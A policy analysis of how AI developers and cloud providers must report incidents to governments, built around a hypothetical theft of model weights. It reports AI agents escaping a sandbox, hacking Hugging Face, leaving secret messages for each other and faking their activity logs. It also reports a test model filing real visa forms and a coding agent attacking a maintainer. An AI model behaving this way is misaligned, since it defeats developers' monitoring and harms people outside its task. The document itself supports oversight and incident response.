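The case for designation is that other sectors now depend heavily on a few models. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Developers have much stronger commercial reasons to protect their own secrets than to warn a hospital abroad.

Frontier developers can afford a duty officer, but cost is a more serious objection for small data centre operators. Large companies can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more business, which could entrench them. American Security Project blames overlapping rules for slowing construction and concentrating the market, which creates single points of failure. Designation could also favour incumbents directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to help with financing and faster permits, and those benefits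 would go to companies already on the list. A government can leave these benefits out of an emergency system without weakening it.

Duplicated duties are a problem, since a large cloud provider in Europe may already deal with one authority under NIS2 and another under DORA. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warns that ANCHOR-CI's extra councils could burden companies with few staff by adding repetitive meetings. The Mercatus Center objects to using the critical infrastructure label at all, because almost anything can qualify under current American policy. That is a good argument against using the label to regulate AI in general, but a weaker one against giving a list of named companies one narrow duty.

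Designating a data centre probably does little to help attackers find it, although some worry that the label tells them where to strike. Capacity, a trade publication, headlined its November 2025 article on the British bill *UK data centres are now national security targets*. But Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and it is unlikely to have needed an official list to find them. A detailed register of where each developer keeps its weights would be far more useful to a thief than the designation, so governments should keep it secret.

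Designation also raises civil liberties concerns. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) reports that the designation the industry is seeking would let companies and federal police exchange more information about Americans. Sources told Boguslaw that the main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics. The article doesn't establish that this is the purpose, but a broad power to share "threat information" could cover information about protesters outside a data centre. An emergency channel needs technical facts about models, intrusions and affected systems, so the law that creates it could exclude information about protest and lawful criticism.

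The most practical objection is that the responsible agency may be unable to do the job. One interviewee in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) complained that Washington keeps naming things critical without creating the means to protect them. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA has lost many of its staff and never replaced its chief AI officer, and the cuts have made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Hayden expects departments to fight over who would lead an AI sector, since Commerce and Treasury have become more prominent in AI policy. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the channel with Beijing, while CAISI, which deals with developers, is in Commerce.

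If CISA became the lead agency, it would still have to pass developers' reports to the office that operates the international line. The designation order could name that office and require it and CISA to staff a shared number at all hours.

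## Meeting legal duties to notify governments

The law already requires some companies to report AI incidents to an authority. In the weekend theft, though, only one kind of report would clearly be due before the hospital network is in trouble, and the cloud provider would file it.

AI laws apply to developers, and in the United States they mostly require a report only after somebody has been hurt. Cyber security laws apply to cloud providers and usually require them to report a break-in even if it has harmed nobody. The table shows the status of the main laws in December 2026.

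| Law | Status | Who reports | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025, Commission fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California |
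| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties start on 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours as in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | None for a single incident |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Applies through national laws, which some states passed late | Cloud and data centre providers, among others | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
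| US CIRCIA | Binds companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect | Larger companies in critical infrastructure sectors | 72 hours |
| China's incident reporting measures | In force since 1 November 2025 | Network operators in China | 1 to 4 hours |

### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these developers, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

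The Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, allows 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber security breach (including theft of model weights), 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model played a part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it is legally required to report but is not bound by these deadlines.

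According to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, a report under the Code must include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Updates are due every four weeks until the incident is over, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

The AI Office may share some of this information abroad. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points to Article 78(5) of the Act, which lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality agreement. The parties have to negotiate that agreement before an emergency.

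California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists four kinds:

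- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
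- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

According to the statute as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a report needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES or the state's attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list doesn't include foreign governments, so a Californian report has to go through the federal government to reach another country. No deadline applies to forwarding it.

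If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell "an authority" suited to the incident, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This deadline applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and under three of the four definitions, someone must already have been harmed. On a literal reading, a stolen model that is about to disrupt a hospital doesn't trigger the deadline until it has injured a patient and may injure others.

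New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law, at 72 hours, but its definition of a reportable incident is no broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Reports must contain the same information as in California. They go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers fund through fees, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office has discretion to forward reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign governments, though the law doesn't make this clear.

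Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines for Illinois. Developers must notify both a state agency and the attorney general, and the deadlines again run from when the developer forms a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so none of the three laws covers a theft that hurts nobody.

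South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to assess risks across each model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The Act doesn't set a deadline for reporting individual incidents. The country's network law separately requires online services to report hacks within 24 hours.

The US federal government has told AI developers to report incidents but has not yet settled how it will receive the reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It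 put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Developers still need to know what counts as an incident and where to send reports.

### What cloud providers must report

NIS2 requires a cloud provider to file three reports on a significant incident. The first is an early warning, due within 24 hours of the provider becoming aware of the incident. In it, the provider has to state only whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The second report is due within 72 hours of the same moment and adds a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the intruder. The final report, with the likely root cause, is due a month after the second.

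These reports go to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT), or another authority, in the state that supervises the provider. A 2024 EU regulation defines "significant" for cloud services. The provider must report if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data that it stores or processes for the service, even if only one customer is affected. Unauthorized copying of model weights would fit this description well.

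Where appropriate, the authority must inform other affected member states and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. CSIRTs may exchange information with their counterparts outside the EU, but NIS2 doesn't oblige them to warn a non-EU country that a thief may target it.

CIRCIA would require companies to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left the details to CISA, whose 2024 draft rule covered a substantial loss of confidentiality, a serious effect on the safety of operations, a disruption of business, and certain break-ins through a cloud provider or other supplier. Reports would describe the incident, the affected systems, the weaknesses exploited and what the company knows about the attacker. CISA would pass them to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. The sharing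 rules were written for federal agencies, so a foreign government would depend on one of them for a warning.

CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. A company should confirm whether the rule has taken effect, and from what date, before it includes the 72-hour deadline in its plan.

China has by far the shortest deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration of China sorts cyber security incidents into four grades and requires reports for the top three. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for their sector. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and there is a national hotline. A report covers the affected system, the time, type and grade of the incident, the damage, the response and a first analysis of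 the cause. A company that can't establish all of this in time may send the basic facts first and the rest later. Provincial offices and sector authorities must pass the most serious reports to the national level within an hour, but the rules don't provide for sending reports abroad.

These rules cover network security, so a Chinese model that misbehaves without breaching or disrupting a network may not trigger them. Separate Chinese rules on generative AI require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users. The Future of Life Institute notes that those duties aren't directly tied to catastrophic events.

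The difference in speed matters for the channel between Washington and Beijing. Chinese officials could learn of a serious network attack on a Chinese developer within hours. If an American developer were attacked, American officials might not find out for days, or might depend on the company choosing to tell them. The Chinese side should understand in advance that if American officials haven't raised an incident, they may not have heard about it yet.

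### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable in California?

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cyber security incident.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. Legislators had broadly chosen this outcome. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments made to address opposition limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

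The remaining possibility is deception, and sources disagree on whether it applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena found the matter "far from clear", noting that the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. Their reading of the exclusion is stronger than KQED's. They were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, because the facts public in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

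Later evidence suggests that they had. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly natural example of deceiving a developer to evade its monitoring. Snow gave his view more than two weeks before the report came out.

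The last requirement is harder to meet. The deception must show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered the incident quite remote from such a catastrophe. A lawyer for the other side could answer that the law lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and that this attack was an example of each. The official reading is defensible, but a cautious developer could reasonably have filed a report once it knew about the logs, if not earlier.

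An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the incident. OpenAI's own state didn't consider the same incident reportable, but the EU notice doesn't prove that EU law required one, because a company may also notify out of caution.

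Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft or escape of model weights, even if no one had been injured. Under SB 53, the developer in the weekend case may never have to report the theft. SB 1047 would probably have required a report by midnight on Monday, though that would still have been too late for the hospital.

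California may soon change its AI safety law, SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown. Four legislators have drafted bills, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). None of these changes had become law as of 1 December, and the new legislature first meets on 7 December.

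### The timetable for the weekend theft

The table assumes that the theft happens in December 2026, that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and that it learns at noon on Sunday that its stolen model is attacking the hospital. Deadlines run in elapsed hours from the event that triggers them, though the formal rules for counting days can add a little time.

| Due (UTC) | Who tells whom | Under | Only if |
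|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 18:00 to midnight | Cloud provider sends an early warning to its CSIRT | NIS2, 24 hours | The supervising state has its NIS2 law in force |
| **Sunday 12:00** | **The stolen model disrupts the hospital network** | | |
| Monday 12:00 | Developer tells a suitable authority | SB 53, 24 hours | Someone is hurt, and further death or serious injury is imminent |
| Monday 18:00 to midnight | Cloud provider sends its CSIRT a first assessment | NIS2, 72 hours | As for the early warning |
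| Monday 18:00 to midnight | Cloud provider reports to CISA | CIRCIA, 72 hours | The final rule is in effect and covers the provider |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Developer reports the disruption to the AI Office | Code of Practice, 2 days | The disruption is serious and irreversible |
| Wednesday, end of day | Developer reports the theft to the AI Office | Code of Practice, 5 days | |
| Wednesday of the next week | Developer reports a death to the AI Office | Code of Practice, 10 days | A patient dies on Sunday |
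| Monday, 15 days after the attack | Developer reports to Cal OES | SB 53, 15 days | Someone is hurt |
| About a month after the first assessment | Cloud provider sends its final report | NIS2 | As for the early warning |

The table gives ranges because the provider may have become "aware" at its own first alarm or only when the developer confirmed the theft. A strict supervisor could count from the alarm.

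Either way, the provider's early warning is the only report in the table due before the attack, and it need not include the most important fact, that the customer's data is a frontier model. The provider could truthfully write only that it suspects a malicious transfer of a customer's data with possible effects abroad. The CSIRT's duty officer may then queue the message with the weekend's other data thefts.

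The developer might owe a similar warning if its online service makes it a cloud provider under NIS2. The 2024 regulation also treats the theft of a company's own trade secrets as a significant incident, and model weights are an obvious example of such secrets. The developer, which knows what the files are, would have to send that warning by midnight on Saturday. Developers with customers in Europe should settle with their supervisor now whether they count as cloud providers, because the answer determines whether they have one day or five to give notice.

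Several laws would not compel a prompt report. New York's and Illinois's laws aren't yet in force, China's measures apply only if the thief's route runs through a network there, and South Korea's law sets no deadline. California would get no mandatory report if the hospital recovers and nobody is hurt. Disclosure to investors has a separate deadline. If the hospital is in the EU, it would have its own 24-hour deadline under NIS2, with its warning due by noon on Monday.

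The developer's own deadlines could also be pushed back by a week or more. The countdown for those triggered by the hospital attack can't start until the developer knows, or at least suspects, that its model is responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, making that link took nine days.

### Conflicting definitions and forms

A company in this position has to decide when each notification period began. In California the period starts on "discovering" an incident, in New York on a "reasonable belief", under NIS2 on becoming "aware", and under the Code on becoming aware of the model's involvement. The weekend case has three plausible starting points, and each leads to a different set of deadlines.

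The required contents also differ. NIS2's early warning takes a few lines, while the Code eventually requires a root cause analysis. California's report must explain why the incident qualifies, which is a legal conclusion. An engineer can fill in the date and description, but a lawyer will want to write the explanation because it amounts to admitting that the statute applies.

Overlapping duties to report incidents are an old problem in cyber security. In 2023, a council led by the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. AI laws add more recipients without removing any existing ones.

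The two companies' accounts can then differ. The provider's warning on Saturday gives the time of the theft as 18:00 on Friday, because that is when its alarm went off. The developer's report on Wednesday gives midnight. Both companies are being honest, but an official who reads the accounts side by side may think they describe two incidents, and an opposing lawyer may later call one of them false. The obvious safeguard is to have one team approve every sentence, but that takes hours, and Saturday's warning cannot wait that long.

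Early findings are often wrong. If a law had required a full explanation within 24 hours of OpenAI's first alert in June, the company would probably have reported a harmless test. The authority would then have had that reassuring report on file when the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

Lawyers can also take over the response. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods describe how lawyers running the response to a breach often tell investigators to put little in writing, and sometimes to produce no report, so that courts can't order the company to hand over the findings. The company and the authorities then have a weaker record of what happened. This advice is reasonable in an ordinary data breach, but in the weekend theft the person drafting the warning would lack details that the hospital needs.

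Developers also seem to have prepared unevenly. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to late 2025, found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SB 53 has since required large developers to publish how they respond to critical incidents. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute in a survey that it had a named incident commander, a duty roster covering all hours and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies. Developers need a roster and a list of contacts in the first hours of an incident, and both cost little.

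### Making the reports fit together

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that ENISA run a single entry point for incident reports. A company would file once, and the system would send the report to the right authorities under NIS2, the data protection rules, DORA and two other EU laws. This would save work for a large cloud provider, which may owe reports under three of these laws at once. The proposal leaves time to build the system after adoption, so companies can't rely on it yet.

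It would help less in the weekend case than its name suggests, because the proposal doesn't include the AI Act's serious-incident reports. The provider's warning and the developer's report would still go to different recipients. Adding the AI Office to the recipients would fix that and let one official see that both companies are describing the same theft. A shared system is also a valuable target for intruders and a single point of failure on a weekend, so it would need a telephone number as a backup.

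Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts a report made for another. California and New York already have a version of this in law. Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and if it fails to, it violates state law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that opts for it, which gives Michael's process in Washington more potential weight than it has by itself. New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of its federal report at the same time. This condition is sensible because the state should still learn of an incident when the developer is spared a separate report.

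Neither California nor New York can recognise a foreign standard under these provisions. A report to the EU's AI Office doesn't satisfy California's reporting duty, even though the EU requires much more. Extending the provisions to trusted foreign regimes would be easy to draft but politically difficult. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York's separate standard is already in tension with the Trump administration's push for one federal law. The administration is unlikely to welcome a state deferring to EU rules.

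A common form is less ambitious and probably more achievable. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. The framework is better suited to comparing incidents afterwards than to raising an alarm, but its main lesson for an emergency form is to keep the compulsory part short. Governments could also agree on a form without agreeing on thresholds. California and the EU could disagree about what is reportable and still record the time of an event in the same way.

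The most useful reform for emergencies is to require a short first notice, followed by updates. NIS2 and China's measures already take this approach, and the British cyber security bill would adopt NIS2's 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. California and New York let developers amend a report, but the full report is due by the first deadline. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where a full report would interfere with containing the damage, with details to follow once the incident is over or when officials ask. They would also make more kinds of incidents reportable, because a lighter duty can cover more events. A short first notice addresses much of the industry's worry about reports that assume the analysis is finished.

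The drawback is that if companies send a notice about every odd transfer, the office that receives them will learn to ignore them. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) count the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape the law for years. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. These two aims conflict unless the state pays for people who can read the reports. California's first annual summary, which Cal OES must produce from January 2027, should give some idea of the volume. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

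A short notice also doesn't guarantee a later investigation. GovAI criticises the EU's regime for not requiring an independent external investigation, and the METR and Redwood inquiry shows why such a requirement matters. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A first notice can leave the investigation and any review of the company's response to a later stage, if there is one.

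A company doesn't need to wait for legislators. It can prepare one first notice now and send the same text to every authority on its list, attaching each law's extra fields afterwards. For the weekend theft, the developer could fill it in within minutes of midnight:

- what happened, in two sentences, with the time in UTC of the first alarm and of the confirmation
- which model, where it was running, and what someone who has the weights could do with it
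- what the company knows, what it suspects and what it has not yet checked, under separate headings
- where the data went, and any addresses or traces that others can search for
- which other authorities and companies have the same notice
- which parts the recipient may pass to other governments, and which it may not
- the name and number of a technical person who will answer all weekend

The third item protects the company if its first suspicion turns out to be wrong, because the notice did not present that suspicion as a finding. With the sixth item, the duty officer does not have to call the company's lawyers at night to ask whether the hospital's government may see the warning. Neither Californian law nor NIS2 requires the sixth item, but any common form that governments agree on should include it.

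## Setting the threshold for an international alert

If companies send short, early notices, an authority will receive far more than it could usefully pass abroad, so someone has to decide which ones another government needs to see at once. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for that decision and proposed their own.

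### Eight questions and three results

The team reviewed AI laws and the alert rules of other fields, including health, finance and nuclear safety. It started with 27 possible factors and kept eight, which an official works through in sequence to reach one of three results. "Escalate" means governments should mobilise together. "Alert" means other countries get information or an offer of support. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, though it may still need a national one.

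1. Was AI a cause? The official answers yes or no and records how confident the answer is. A confident no ends the assessment. If the evidence is unclear, the case stays open while someone finds out more.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military or national security uses. The framework excludes nothing, so that officials see every incident that could do severe harm.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of the weights of a model that would be significantly useful for doing harm without its safeguards, unless someone has confirmed containment; and a developer that can't confirm its ability to correct or shut down a system. Any of them means escalate, even if the event has hurt nobody.
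4. Is the incident part of a pattern? It is if it shares a root cause with another recent incident. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The official then adds up the harm of the whole group.
5. How severe is the harm? The framework has ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and a scale of five levels. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any category means escalate.
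6. Does the response need more than one country? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalate. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if another country has to help contain it or if it is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. Has a contained incident done permanent damage with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
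8. Was it a near miss? If it could have reached level 4 or 5, and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries, the result is an alert. The official discards whatever is left.

Only an office that receives reports from several companies can tell whether incidents form a pattern. The 2026 break-ins by four developers' models look like the same behaviour, but an office that relied on public disclosures would have missed Google's case for months.

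### The test on ten incidents

The questions were applied to ten documented incidents, chosen to cover the main severe risks and some awkward edge cases. Details such as the number of countries affected were then varied to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by a Chinese-linked state group using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised images of real people, including children, made with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
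| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's AI targeting systems; OpenAI's failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada |

The ricin plot was ruled out at the first question because no public evidence linked it to AI. If a model had given expert help, the case would have been escalated immediately. The paper raises the possibility that suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" result, which seems sensible.

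The paper excludes the targeting systems from its test because they are military, even though its framework is supposed to exclude nothing. These systems would otherwise have been the most severe case in the test. The paper suggests that such cases could at least be referred elsewhere and recorded.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the future attacker's account over violent activity but had not told the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold. The paper uses the shooting to show that a company can see a warning sign without seeing the harm that follows. Yet the framework's first question excludes the case because the model did not cause the shooting, even though this is the kind of unreported warning sign the paper is concerned with.

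The test shows that people can apply the questions to real events. It is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since the authors did the rating themselves and had no agreed correct results to compare with. They also give inconsistent explanations of why the Grok images escalated. In one passage they attribute the escalation to the severity question, and in another they rate the harm at level 3 and attribute the escalation to the harm's spread across borders.

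The evidence has a bigger gap for the weekend theft, because none of the ten incidents involved stolen weights. In the detailed results, the only case that escalated because of an immediate trigger was the invented version of the ricin plot, so the support for those triggers comes from argument rather than real incidents.

The framework also works poorly for continuous harm. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Harm like this is always spreading across borders, so it would justify a permanent escalation, which would be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise above a baseline, as banks do with fraud. An emergency channel could carry only the sudden rises and leave the baseline to routine exchanges.

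### Acting before anyone is hurt

Most current legal definitions apply only after harm is confirmed. Gomez and colleagues argue that this can't work for some of the worst events, because the developer that sees the danger begin often can't see the damage. In the weekend theft, a rule that requires both the theft and the harm will produce a report only after somebody has connected the two. The EU's Code of Practice covers the theft itself, but it allows developers five days to report it.

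*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) recommends acting before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. It also recommends working out who can observe each stage of an incident and setting the trigger at a stage someone can observe. For stolen weights, the trigger would be the developer confirming that the weights were copied.

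The International Health Regulations offer a precedent from public health. They require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. Nobody has to assess the case's severity first. By the time deaths prove that an outbreak is serious, it is much harder to stop.

The comparison with smallpox has a weakness, because a laboratory can test for smallpox, whereas "significant uplift in misuse risk" is a judgement on which experts could disagree. Governments could avoid most of these disputes by agreeing in advance on a list of models whose theft always meets the threshold, and updating it as developers release new ones.

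Some older rules go further and require reports of events that were never close to causing harm. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes a nuclear operator that had to notify the American regulator in 2024 after a secondary containment facility was out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Ortega wants a similar rule for AI. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model does not threaten national security, and would then have to report any event that weakens a claim in it. Ortega concedes that this rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, so an agency might have to review the documents first.

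A duty this broad could discourage voluntary warnings, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, and make serious reports easier to miss. These are good reasons not to send every weakened claim abroad, but they are much less convincing as objections to the three immediate triggers, which should rarely apply.

Near misses can go through a different channel from emergencies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A government could require reports of events that trigger an immediate alert and accept most near-miss reports through a voluntary channel. It would send a near-miss report abroad only if it exposed a severe weakness that other developers may share.

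### How many alerts would be false?

A hypothetical example makes the worry about buried signals easier to judge. Suppose an office receives 1,000 alarms a year, of which 5 are real emergencies. Its filter catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the rest.

If 5 of 1,000 alarms a year are real emergencies, a filter that passes 90% of real emergencies and 5% of harmless alarms will produce about 54 alerts a year, or roughly one a week. On average, 4.5 of these alerts (8%) will be real and about 50 will be false. Most alerts are false despite the filter's apparent accuracy because harmless alarms far outnumber real emergencies.

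If the office caught every real emergency, the share of its alerts that are real would rise only to 9%. If it instead wrongly passed on 1% of harmless alarms rather than 5%, that share would rise to 31%. To make its alerts more believable, the office should therefore work mainly on recognising harmless events.

A second check helps a great deal if it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

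| Rule | Sent abroad each year | Share that is real | Real emergencies missed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 54 alerts | 8% | 0.5 |
| Alert only after two checks | 6.5 alerts | 62% | 0.95 |
| Notice after one check, full alert after two | 54 notices, of which 6.5 become full alerts | 8% of notices, 62% of full alerts | 0.5 get no message, 0.45 get only a notice |

Requiring two checks nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies, from one every two years to about one a year. The second check also takes time, and if both reviewers rely on the same misleading log, they will tend to make the same mistake. If the second check therefore removed only half of the remaining false alarms, just 14% of the alerts would be real.

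The graded system in the last row is probably the best choice. A notice would only be a request that other governments look for certain addresses or traces, so a mistaken one would waste little effort. A full alert would be a request to wake ministers or disconnect systems. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unseen. Grading the alerts reduces the problem of false positives without making the problem of false negatives much worse.

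The Gomez framework grades incidents mostly by kind and records confidence separately. A message between governments needs both the grade and the confidence level, because a possible theft of a very dangerous model and a confirmed theft of a weaker one call for different responses. Governments also need to know how their grades compare. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official Chinese guidelines that sort security incidents in generative AI services into four levels of severity. If an American system had two levels, the two governments would need to agree on a conversion before anyone used the emergency channel.

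### Is 24 hours fast enough?

Ortega would require developers to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. They could call a telephone line or send a form to a mailbox, both monitored at all hours. The form would describe what led to the incident, its effects and what the developer has done about it. Ortega accepts that a developer may understand little about the incident after a day, but thinks the agency's need to contain the damage justifies the deadline.

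Ortega's proposal sets the same time limit as NIS2 does for cloud providers. The limit starts running earlier than California's 24-hour deadline because the event doesn't need to have harmed or endangered anyone. However, the proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would exclude the theft of an unreleased one.

In the weekend theft, Ortega's deadline would be midnight on Saturday. The government would then have 12 hours to check the report, send it abroad and reach the hospital, which is possible only if every email is read promptly. The older rules that Ortega cites often set shorter deadlines. American nuclear operators have between 1 and 24 hours, depending on severity, and airlines must report an accident immediately. AI developers could have one hour for the immediate triggers and 24 hours for everything else. An hour is enough for a company that has prepared its first notice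 in advance.

### The weekend theft at three moments

At 18:00 on Friday, the cloud provider knows only that an unusual amount of data is leaving a customer's machines. It doesn't know whether the data is a model, so no immediate trigger applies, and there is no known harm. It is too early for an international alert, but the provider should keep the case open while it telephones the developer.

The provider could shorten the next six hours by agreeing with the developer beforehand which machines hold frontier weights. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies file "if-then" plans that state what would make them act and what they would do. A plan for this case might be to block any large unexplained transfer from those machines before investigating it.

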